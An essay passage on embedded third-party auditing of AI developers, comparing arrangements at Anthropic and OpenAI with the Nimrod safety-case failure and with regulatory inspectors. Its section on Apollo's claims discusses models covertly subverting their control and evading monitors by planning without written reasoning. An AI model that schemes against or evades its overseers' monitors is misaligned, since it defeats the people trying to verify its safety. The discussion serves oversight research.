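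Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Apollo argues that the trouble arose long before the finished version that testers normally see, so no test of that version could have caught it. This is a good reason for auditors to look earlier, but it doesn't show that they need to work on site, since a developer could send early versions out for testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, gives reasons for working on site. A developer can control sensitive material more tightly when the auditor reads it there, and an auditor with access to staff and documents can study risks that depend on internal practice. GovAI wanted the work to be continuous, with a detailed report at least every quarter. It recommended starting with the monitoring and permissions of internal AI agents and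 the alignment of the models.

### What the companies promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the training process and the resulting models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is a weaker promise, because a company can work with an auditor while giving it little access.

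More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), about what would make such a scheme credible. They wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different expertise and give them the same access as its own senior risk assessors, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and could go straight to the company's board. The company could make only temporary redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as security and customers' privacy. The signatories also wanted protection against retaliation, including hostile lawsuits and the loss of funding.

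Some of the signatories run organisations that do this kind of evaluation, so they had an interest in seeing more of it. But a few of the conditions would cost such organisations money, particularly the one that bars an embedded evaluator from doing other significant business with the developers.

OpenAI published its own preferences four days after the letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these preferences included four areas of work and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

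### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. In its statement on independent evaluators, Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. It wanted METR to see that information and publish "reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic also said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

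Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes more of the terms. The six can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR publishes its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices.

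Anthropic also gave up the veto it had over METR's earlier reviews. It can still require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

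METR had been working inside Anthropic since August 12. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about six person-months, compared with four for the whole review of DeepMind's case. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

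In a result published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. An outsider would want to see the evidence for such uncertain numbers, but Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence.

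The redaction terms for this assessment were much wider than the ones Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR reported that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had started work two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable safety reason, but a company would also want to do this for commercial reasons, and an outsider can't tell the two motives apart.

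METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it. Publication might therefore not have settled the matter, but it would have allowed other scientists to try.

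### Four auditors at OpenAI

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce that gave each a defined task and the access suited to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of most of the agreements. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its own terms in unusual detail.

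| Auditor | Task | What it may examine | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and training snapshots, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models in order to monitor and debug training | Model internals, using Goodfire's own software | Some of what it learns; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |
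| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning that the company's own tests and monitors missed | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | One report, on released models only |

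Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot starting in early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second project, to test OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it evaluates for a fair market payment that does not depend on the result. It does not let anyone work on an evaluation of an organisation in which they have a financial interest.

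Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It agreed not to publish any results about such models, even though their internal use was one of the main reasons for placing auditors inside the companies. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models and badly on an unreleased one, it can publish only the first finding. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will see them.

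OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, which could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. Transluce may announce that redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right, and OpenAI may not ask it to remove something simply because a finding is unfavourable. That rule is useful but may be hard to enforce, because most unfavourable findings rest on confidential evidence and OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead.

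If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and if that doesn't resolve it, raise its concerns with the committee directly. No outside arbitrator is involved, but the committee is a better judge of such a dispute than the staff whose tests Transluce is examining.

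OpenAI may also request delays. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods", a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first and waits for a repair before publishing. Waiting makes good sense if an assessor discovers how to switch off OpenAI's monitors, but much less if the assessor finds that a safety claim was never supported. An attacker can't exploit that finding, and the company may make the decision that depended on the claim before anyone outside learns about the problem.

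### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had already proposed that the developer make specific safety claims, which an embedded assessor then verifies or falsifies in public. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about scheming that a developer must be able to make with confidence. "Subversion" here means a model's attempt to undermine its own alignment or control, or that of its successors.

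1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke the model suggest that it has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion during use inside the company.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim is much easier to falsify than to verify, because a single genuine attempt refutes it, while verifying it requires showing that no attempt occurred in any session. The evidence for it also depends on the fourth claim. Suppose a monitor catches each attempt independently with 90% probability. A model that made three attempts would escape notice only once in a thousand cases, so an empty log would be strong evidence that it had made fewer. But if the model can plan without writing its plans down, the monitor will miss all three attempts for the same reason, and an empty log will be very weak evidence.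 An auditor should therefore test the fourth claim before placing much confidence in the third.

Apollo's four tasks at OpenAI match Apollo's own list almost word for word. This gives the audit a clear target, whereas the reviewers of DeepMind's case had to guess what DeepMind meant by severe harm. It also means that Apollo has had a large part in writing the claims it will test. In a normal safety case, the developer states what it believes and defends it. If Apollo falsifies one of these claims, OpenAI could reply that it never relied on that claim. The finding would still be true, but OpenAI could dismiss it in a way it couldn't if it had publicly made the claim itself before the work began.

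An assessor may also lack the access or time to verify or falsify a claim, and Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to "meta-transparency", Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, as essential to the pilot.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 transcripts of internal use, ten of which contain an attempt at subversion, and lets an auditor read 1,000 chosen at random. The chance that the auditor sees none of the ten is about 60%. Reporting "We found no attempts" would be honest but nearly useless to readers unless the auditor is allowed to add that it read only one transcript in twenty. If the developer chose the transcripts, readers need to know that even more.

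### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In its announcement, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the auditors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomed the programme and thought OpenAI had chosen good auditors, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the Accord required no more than this.

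The rules on talking to staff seem the most damaging. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer with a concern would have to let the company know that she wanted to discuss it. METR had a better arrangement with Anthropic in 2025, when it could contact employees privately.

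Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule has some justification, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip, and a published error would be hard to retract. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But OpenAI still chooses which statements to confirm, and it may be least willing to confirm the leads that are most useful to an auditor.

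OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That is probably true, and it doesn't contradict the critics, because an auditor can have deep access to a few things and none to the rest.

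The point about standards is weaker than it sounds, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and its AEF-1 standard for third-party evaluations already had early users. OpenAI did not have to follow any such standard, but Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

On the announced terms, Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to the September promise. But Anthropic's published results so far come from work with very broad redactions, and OpenAI's auditors have not yet published theirs.

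### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison holds for their daily work, since both sit among the staff, read internal records, and get to know an institution too complicated to understand from what it publishes.

They differ in what happens when the institution refuses. In the United States, federal law lets the examiner of a national bank investigate all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing the examination is punishable by up to five years in prison. The examiner reports to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, or remove its officers. A bank can sometimes change regulators by changing its charter, but it must always have a regulator.

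METR can't demand any of this from Anthropic. It can ask for a document but can't compel Anthropic to produce it, and an employee who misleads METR isn't obstructing a government examination. It also can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority applies as much to working in Anthropic's office as it did to sharing a draft. Bills before Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies are closer to the banking model.

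METR can publish its findings, which gives it one advantage over a bank examiner. Examiners' reports are normally confidential, and even the bank may not release them without permission, so the public relies on the examiner's agency to act on them. METR has no such agency, so publication is its main source of influence. A redaction therefore limits METR more than it would limit an examiner, who can still show secret evidence to an official with the power to act.

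The banking model also suggests that paying an auditor need not give a company much influence over it. The Comptroller's office gets most of its money from fees on the banks it supervises, but the banks have to pay whatever the examiners find, so the fees give them little influence over the result. A developer that pays an auditor nothing but can withdraw the auditor's access after a harsh report has more influence than a bank does.

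### How much an auditor can vouch for

An auditor who works in the company's offices may still depend on the company for most of what they know. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels depend on how deeply the auditor investigates and how much they take on trust. For the hypothetical developer that claims its agent breaks out in fewer than 1% of attempts, the levels might apply as follows.

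| Level | What the auditor could conclude | What it would still take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Whether the evidence it received supports the claim about this agent | Much of what the company provides, including the trial records | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | The same, and whether the company's wider practices keep such agents under control | Less, because it can check more statements against internal records | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
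| AAL-3 | The same, across the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions again, though not yet the absence of serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived it in a way that matters, for example by deleting the records of failed trials | Very little | Not yet feasible |

A level describes the audit, not the system, so an AAL-1 audit might find excellent evidence of safety and an AAL-2 audit might find that the developer's controls are ineffective. The levels are most useful for keeping readers from assuming that all outside reviews are equally thorough.

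On this scale, METR's team at Anthropic appears to be working towards AAL-2, since it can use internal tools and question staff about the company as well as its models. Transluce had six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests, which looks more like AAL-1 with better access than usual. Neither is close to AAL-4. Six people can't read everything a company like Anthropic produces, and a company that meant to deceive them could keep incriminating material out of the systems they use.

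Brundage and colleagues also recommended that auditors choose their own measures and criteria when the company's are inadequate. Riskin would have called this a broad approach to the problem. A finding should state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a sound conclusion misleading within days. An embedded assessor is well placed to notice such a change, while an outsider may learn of it months later, as happened with the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several of the contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would presumably do some of the audits they recommend, but the levels are so demanding that their own organisations' current work would rate near the bottom.

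### When an auditor starts to advise

Assessors who see engineers every day will be very tempted to help them. Suppose an assessor overhears an engineer planning 50 trials for the next model, when a bound of 1% takes 299 clean trials. It would be perverse for her to keep quiet and then find the claim unsupported three months later. She can tell the engineer the right number without endangering her independence, because anyone can check the calculation and she will have no reason to defend it later.

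The auditor has a harder choice when the engineer asks whether the test environment is realistic enough. If she says yes, he will build the test and the safety case will eventually rely on it. She will then be judging her own advice, at a company where she now knows everybody. She could instead ask him what might reveal to the agent that it is being tested, which leaves the judgement with him for now, with little inconvenience to him. Or she could answer plainly and let a colleague judge the test.

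Goodfire's work for OpenAI is advisory by design. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. Such work is legitimate and may do more for safety than another critical report. But OpenAI lists Goodfire with the other three as an embedded assessor, which encourages the public to see it as a check on the company. Kovach and Love wanted mediators who evaluate to say so in the name of the service, and labeling Goodfire's work as advisory would similarly prevent confusion here.

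Working inside a company has not stopped METR from disagreeing with it. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR's reviewers published a conclusion about the company's early warning threshold in their November review that Anthropic had not reached, though the disagreement was fairly mild.

An auditor can advise freely if the developer has no control over what the auditor later publishes. The most important protection is therefore Anthropic's October concession that it cannot block a report. Redaction rules are the next most important. They must set in advance which categories of information can be removed, because a company that can remove anything non-public can take out the auditor's reasons and leave only the opinion. The auditor must also be able to say what it asked for and did not get. Transluce has promised to publish its requests, OpenAI's answers, and the effect of any refusal on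 its conclusions, which makes a quiet refusal much less attractive to OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. This matters more for embedded staff than for outsiders, because an assessor who hopes to be hired by a team working nearby has a reason to be agreeable. Brundage and colleagues also recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors.

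An auditor's chance of being invited back is harder to protect. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter asked for safeguards against retaliation, but a developer that dislikes a report can let the arrangement lapse without suing anyone or cutting any funding. Transluce's pilot should end in January 2027, and the details of the fuller assessment meant to follow it are not yet settled. Transluce may well be finishing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI for the deeper access it wants next.

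## The independent adviser on the Nimrod aircraft safety case

The auditor programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI are only months old, so nobody can say yet what those auditors have missed. An official inquiry did establish what the independent adviser missed in the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had written the first two phases of the safety case for a Ministry of Defence (MOD) team, which produced the third phase itself. The independent adviser was QinetiQ, a defence technology company.

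The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to investigate. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have caught the danger and prevented the accident. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, points out that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers, worked on MOD premises and borrowed some of his staff from the ministry, much as an embedded assessor might. Pennington still thought Haddon-Cave's conclusions left no doubt about his independence. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name. According to *The Independent*, five were from the MOD, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ.

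### How the fire hazard got through

The danger had built up over twenty years. In about 1969 the Nimrod's original manufacturer fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried very hot air. British Aerospace, the manufacturer's successor, connected another hot duct to the cross-feed duct in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the hot ductwork. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, that part of the aircraft had no fire protection and the crew could not reach it.

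Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems had to identify hazards, assess each one and show that it was under control. It left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning this work was unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning they had no risk category. Many had only a vague recommendation for further work. The two percentages overlap, because the duct fire, which the safety case listed as Hazard H73, was both open and unclassified.

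BAE Systems presented its work at handover meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that BAE Systems gave the MOD team and QinetiQ the misleading impression at these meetings that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. QinetiQ had sent somebody who was inadequately briefed, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, in breach of the relevant regulations and standards.

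The MOD team signed off too, and then rated the outstanding risks itself. It classed the risk of a duct fire as "Tolerable", but Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. According to a BBC report copied into an online forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, the team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest into the deaths that a meeting in August 2004 had graded the risk of an explosion "improbable". Baber accepted that somebody had made a mistake in the hazard assessment. In November 2004, a few months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

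| Organisation | Job | What it did with BAE Systems' reports | Haddon-Cave's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Wrote phases 1 and 2 | Left large gaps and implied that the work was complete | "Substantial responsibility" |
| MOD Nimrod team | Commissioned the work and carried out phase 3 | Did not read them carefully, signed them off | "Substantial responsibility" |
| QinetiQ | Independent adviser | Read none of them, signed them off | "A share of responsibility" |

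### An unclear job or an unread report

QinetiQ might have failed because of the kind of adviser it was. Haddon-Cave found that it never clarified its role, and called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". He also found that the MOD team had failed to properly appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case. Because QinetiQ was already the independent adviser, the similar titles may have made the lack of a properly appointed auditor harder to notice.

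QinetiQ's history may have contributed to its decision to sign. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-Fourth Report* explains that the government created QinetiQ in 2001 by dividing up an agency that had given the MOD independent advice on equipment. Part of the MOD's source of advice became a company with the MOD as its customer in the same year that work on the safety case began. QinetiQ therefore had a commercial reason to be agreeable, but that may not be why it signed.

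The simpler explanation is that QinetiQ did not do the work. No definition of an adviser's role allows the adviser to approve a report without reading it. Even Stulberg's facilitator has to know the subject well enough to ask good questions, and an evaluator has to defend an opinion about the reports. QinetiQ's representatives had not read them, so they were not in a position to do either job.

The evidence favours this second explanation. The MOD team did not read the reports carefully either, although as the customer it clearly should have, so a vague role can't explain the failure it shared with QinetiQ. Even a perfect contract would have left BAE Systems' misleading account unchallenged if the reports had still gone unread, but one attentive reader would have known about the gaps before the handover meetings, even under the vague contract.

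This example can't show whether that reader would have spoken up. The real test of an accommodating adviser comes when it knows about a serious problem and has to raise it with a customer who wants to finish. QinetiQ never faced that test because it had not read enough to have an objection, and the main evidence of its compliance is that it signed.

Still, the unclear role probably made the neglect easier. If the contract had required a written opinion on each hazard, QinetiQ could hardly have produced one without reading the reports, and a missing opinion would have been obvious to the MOD. Haddon-Cave seems to have agreed, since he recommended giving "paramountcy" to "arms-length contractual clarity" in the MOD's dealings with industry.

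Haddon-Cave also identified a cause that affected everyone involved: they assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became paperwork. A long safe record is evidence, but only about the aircraft as it was at the time. The permanent refuelling equipment, which he considered the most likely source of the fuel, dated from about 1989, so the Nimrod had been flying with it for only about fifteen years at the time of the handover.

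### How little reading it would have taken

BAE Systems' conduct only partly excuses QinetiQ. Consistent lies might have fooled METR too, but QinetiQ could easily have checked BAE Systems' misleading account of its progress. Haddon-Cave blamed both the MOD team and QinetiQ for not reading the reports properly, which makes sense only if a careful reader would have found the problem in them.

A spot check would probably have been enough to show that many hazards were still open. With 40% of the hazards open, if someone at QinetiQ had looked up five at random, the chance of finding none open would have been about 8%. With ten, it would have been about 0.6%, and the typical result would have been four open hazards. Finding open hazards in the sample would have given QinetiQ an obvious reason to ask at the meeting how many were open in total, and BAE Systems would have had to answer or openly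 avoid the question. The check would not have shown which hazard was going to cause a fire.

A facilitative auditor might then have asked the MOD team how it planned to deal with the open hazards, and an evaluative one might have written that the reports did not support the claim that the task was complete.

### When silence counts as approval

The Nimrod is an imperfect example of an auditor whose mere presence is taken for approval, because QinetiQ eventually signed off the work. Its silence mattered at the earlier handover meetings, where BAE Systems implied that everything was in order and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, attended but raised nothing of substance. The MOD team could easily have concluded that QinetiQ had no objections, while QinetiQ could have taken the MOD team's calm as a sign of satisfaction. In his summary, Haddon-Cave does not trace anyone's reasoning in this detail,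 but he says that representatives of both groups were "lulled into a false sense of security".

An auditor's silence is informative only if the auditor would have spoken up about a problem. An adviser who has not read the reports is as likely to stay silent about a bad safety case as about a good one, so the silence scores zero on Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence. A signature from someone who signs everything they receive also scores zero. But the other people at the meeting usually don't know what the adviser has read, and they may give the silence as much weight as if the adviser had studied every page.

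This can make a careless adviser worse than none. A team that knows nobody else has checked the work has a reason to check it, but an independent adviser can lead the team to believe this has already been done. Although three organisations supported the safety case by the end of the handover, the second and third had mostly relied on the first, so there was less protection than there appeared to be.

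QinetiQ's representative could have prevented much of this by telling the meeting that QinetiQ had not read the reports. Saying so required no technical knowledge, and it would have been neither a question nor an opinion about the aircraft. It would at least have stopped anyone from mistaking attendance for a review. AI developers can also gain credit by naming their embedded assessors months before those assessors publish anything.

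### The companies' answers

BAE Systems' first response was that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*. This is partly fair, because most of the wreckage disappeared and Haddon-Cave could name only the most likely source of the fuel. But he had no doubt about what ignited it, and uncertainty about the fuel's source is no defence against the complaint that BAE Systems had failed to assess the fire hazard properly.

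The same organisation apologised unreservedly, in *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, for failures to apply internal procedures during the safety review between 2001 and 2004. The statement refers to the organisation only as "the Company", and the dates would fit either BAE Systems or QinetiQ.

QinetiQ first asked for time to digest the findings, then appointed Robert Nelson, a retired High Court judge, to oversee an investigation. *Sir Robert Nelson to head independent review for QinetiQ*, the company's announcement, added that it had suspended the two employees named in the Review on full pay and given all its airworthiness advisory projects an extra reporting line. Nelson's work included assessing how much weight Haddon-Cave's criticisms deserved and how QinetiQ could make its safety work independent and effective. GovConWire (2010) reported in April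 that QinetiQ had accepted his recommendation to appoint a Group Safety Director. QinetiQ's chairman said Nelson had found substantial improvements since 2004 but that more were needed.

An extra reporting line could help with both faults in QinetiQ's work, provided the second person asks to see the evidence and doesn't simply add another signature.

### What Haddon-Cave wanted changed

Haddon-Cave made independence one of his four principles for military airworthiness, along with leadership, people and simplicity. In December 2009, he welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for a new regulator (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*). The regulator, now called the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), began work in April 2010. It can issue binding airworthiness directives, whereas QinetiQ could only advise. Engineers in airworthiness posts can also contact it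 without going through their superiors.

He wanted the MOD to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and to have the regulator and the armed services write them instead of contractors. People who flew and maintained the aircraft would play a major part, and the regulator would own each case. This ownership risked making the regulator judge its own document, and the MOD sensibly changed it. Under the MOD's version, the commanders responsible for operating an aircraft own its safety case, an independent party checks it, and the MAA audits it throughout the aircraft's life.

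Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". He defined a risk case as reasonable confirmation that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, whereas the risk cases that Feakins and colleagues warned about are arguments that a system is dangerous. The MOD accepted Haddon-Cave's definition for aircraft but kept the old name because it thought a new one would cause confusion.

Audits under the new arrangements could still examine the process and ignore the product. An auditor can confirm that a company held every required meeting and collected every signature without noticing that nobody read the report. Haddon-Cave included process-only audits in his list of what was wrong with safety cases, which Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reproduces. He repeated the complaint in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case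 Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), where he also criticised outsourcing and "paper safety". The MAA's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, now uses the Nimrod to illustrate common pitfalls.

In 2012 an outside panel, the MAA External Audit Panel, checked the MAA's progress. In *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, it marked the recommendation for a single, concise safety case for each aircraft as completed because the regulations now required one. That requirement did not prove that anyone had written a shorter safety case, and the panel stated that it had not examined in detail whether the cases had become slimmer. It also stated that it had not established how well MOD staff performed as "intelligent customers" of industry. Readers could therefore tell which of its conclusions rested on an inspection. The panel also reported that the MAA had never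 been fully staffed, which limited how much the MAA could inspect.

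## Field studies of inspectors and auditors who report to a regulator

After the Nimrod inquiry, Britain created a regulator that could give orders as well as advice. Inspectors of farms, building sites and factories have had that power for much longer, and researchers have studied how they use it. This research helps answer the worry that an AI auditor can be open and helpful with a developer only while nothing legal depends on the result. Studies of farm and building inspectors show how far inspectors with legal power can cooperate with the people they inspect. An experiment in India tested whether pollution auditors' reports were accurate when they had legal consequences.

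### Helpful inspectors and rigid ones

Peter May, a political scientist at the University of Washington, and Søren Winter studied the municipal inspectors who enforce environmental rules on Danish farms. In *Revurdering af håndhævelsesstile i regulering*, May and Winter (2000) found that inspectors' style had two dimensions, which they called formalism and coercion. An inspector can insist on every detail of the rules without threatening anyone, or overlook small faults and threaten a farmer over a large one. Scholars had usually placed inspectors on a single scale from flexible to rigid. Riskin made a similar correction in 2003, when he distinguished having an opinion from pushing it.

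An earlier article, May and Winter's *Håndhævelse og efterlevelse af regulering* (1999), found that the decisions of the municipalities that employed the inspectors affected compliance more than the inspectors' own styles did. Farmers complied better where the municipality inspected more often, concentrated on the major items and used third parties. Being tough helped individual inspectors up to a point, beyond which threats could backfire.

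May and Winter also found evidence that farming organisations had captured the enforcement process by gaining undue influence over the officials who were supposed to check their members. They therefore advised caution about cooperative enforcement, even in a country that values consultation. The evidence doesn't settle whether friendliness led to capture, because municipalities already under farmers' influence might have preferred friendly inspectors.

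The result about frequent inspection is consistent with *Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations* (Ishwardat et al., 2024), which combined the findings of 35 articles and found mixed results for sanctions but better ones for inspections. An auditor's manner may matter less than what the auditor inspects and how often.

*Compliance Motivations* (May 2004) takes the same approach to building inspectors in the United States. In 2000, May sent a questionnaire to 461 homebuilders in 14 cities in western Washington, and 260 answered. The builders rated how trustworthy, fair, helpful, knowledgeable, easy to work with, threatening, picky, rigid and thorough their local inspectors were. The ratings again fell into two groups. May called one formalism, which ran from flexible to rigid and picky. He called the other facilitation, which ran from threatening and uncooperative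 to helpful and friendly, and described it as essentially the reverse of coercion in the Danish study.

"Facilitative" has a different meaning here than in mediation. A house in these cities goes through three to sixteen inspections, and the builder cannot get an occupancy permit without them. If an inspector who is facilitative in May's sense finds that a handrail is too low, she explains the rule, suggests a cheap repair and comes back the next morning. She has still judged the handrail, and the builder still has to fix it. Riskin would call her evaluative, and she can prescribe as well. None of the nine characteristics measures whether an inspector keeps her assessment to herself, so good results for facilitative inspectors are not evidence that an auditor should withhold judgement.

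### Cooperation with a permit at stake

The Washington study shows that inspectors with legal power can still be friendly. May's team accompanied inspectors in four of the cities on 15 sets of inspections. The inspectors often suggested how to fix a violation and gave a verbal warning when they could have issued a citation or a fine. Eighty percent of the builders thought a violation was likely to lead to a second inspection, but only 29% called fear of fines or sanctions an important reason for complying. Far more named their reputation for building good houses (93%), a duty to comply (83%), and the wish to avoid delays (76%).

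Homebuilding may be an unusually easy setting for this kind of cooperation. Inspectors expect to find faults, most faults have a known fix, and buyers want a sound house. But if an AI auditor objects that a test environment is unrealistic, nobody may know how to build a better one, and the developer may have a release date to meet.

The figures also come from the builders' own answers. May checked some of these answers against field measurements in a small sample of homes. The two had a correlation of 0.73 for how often inspectors found faults, which is reassuring. The check doesn't settle cause and effect, because a builder whose houses always pass has good reason to find the inspector friendly.

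May and Robert Wood used the same survey in 2003 to study how inspectors' styles affect what builders know. According to May's summary in *Regulatory Implementation* (2005), facilitative inspectors helped the less knowledgeable builders understand the rules, but the benefit could disappear when different inspectors gave different advice or the advice changed over time. In the survey, 57% of builders called such inconsistency an obstacle to compliance. May concludes from this and other research that inspectors' styles appreciably affect compliance and cooperation as well as understanding.

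AI developers could face the same trouble if one auditor accepts 95% confidence and another insists on 99%. Even if both auditors are courteous and their standards defensible, the developer learns little about what the next auditor will accept.

Loyens and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to experience an inspector's style as more punitive than the inspector intends, though they sometimes welcome a formal relationship. Mediators have the same problem when a party hears a neutral question as a verdict, but an inspector's power to penalise probably makes it worse.

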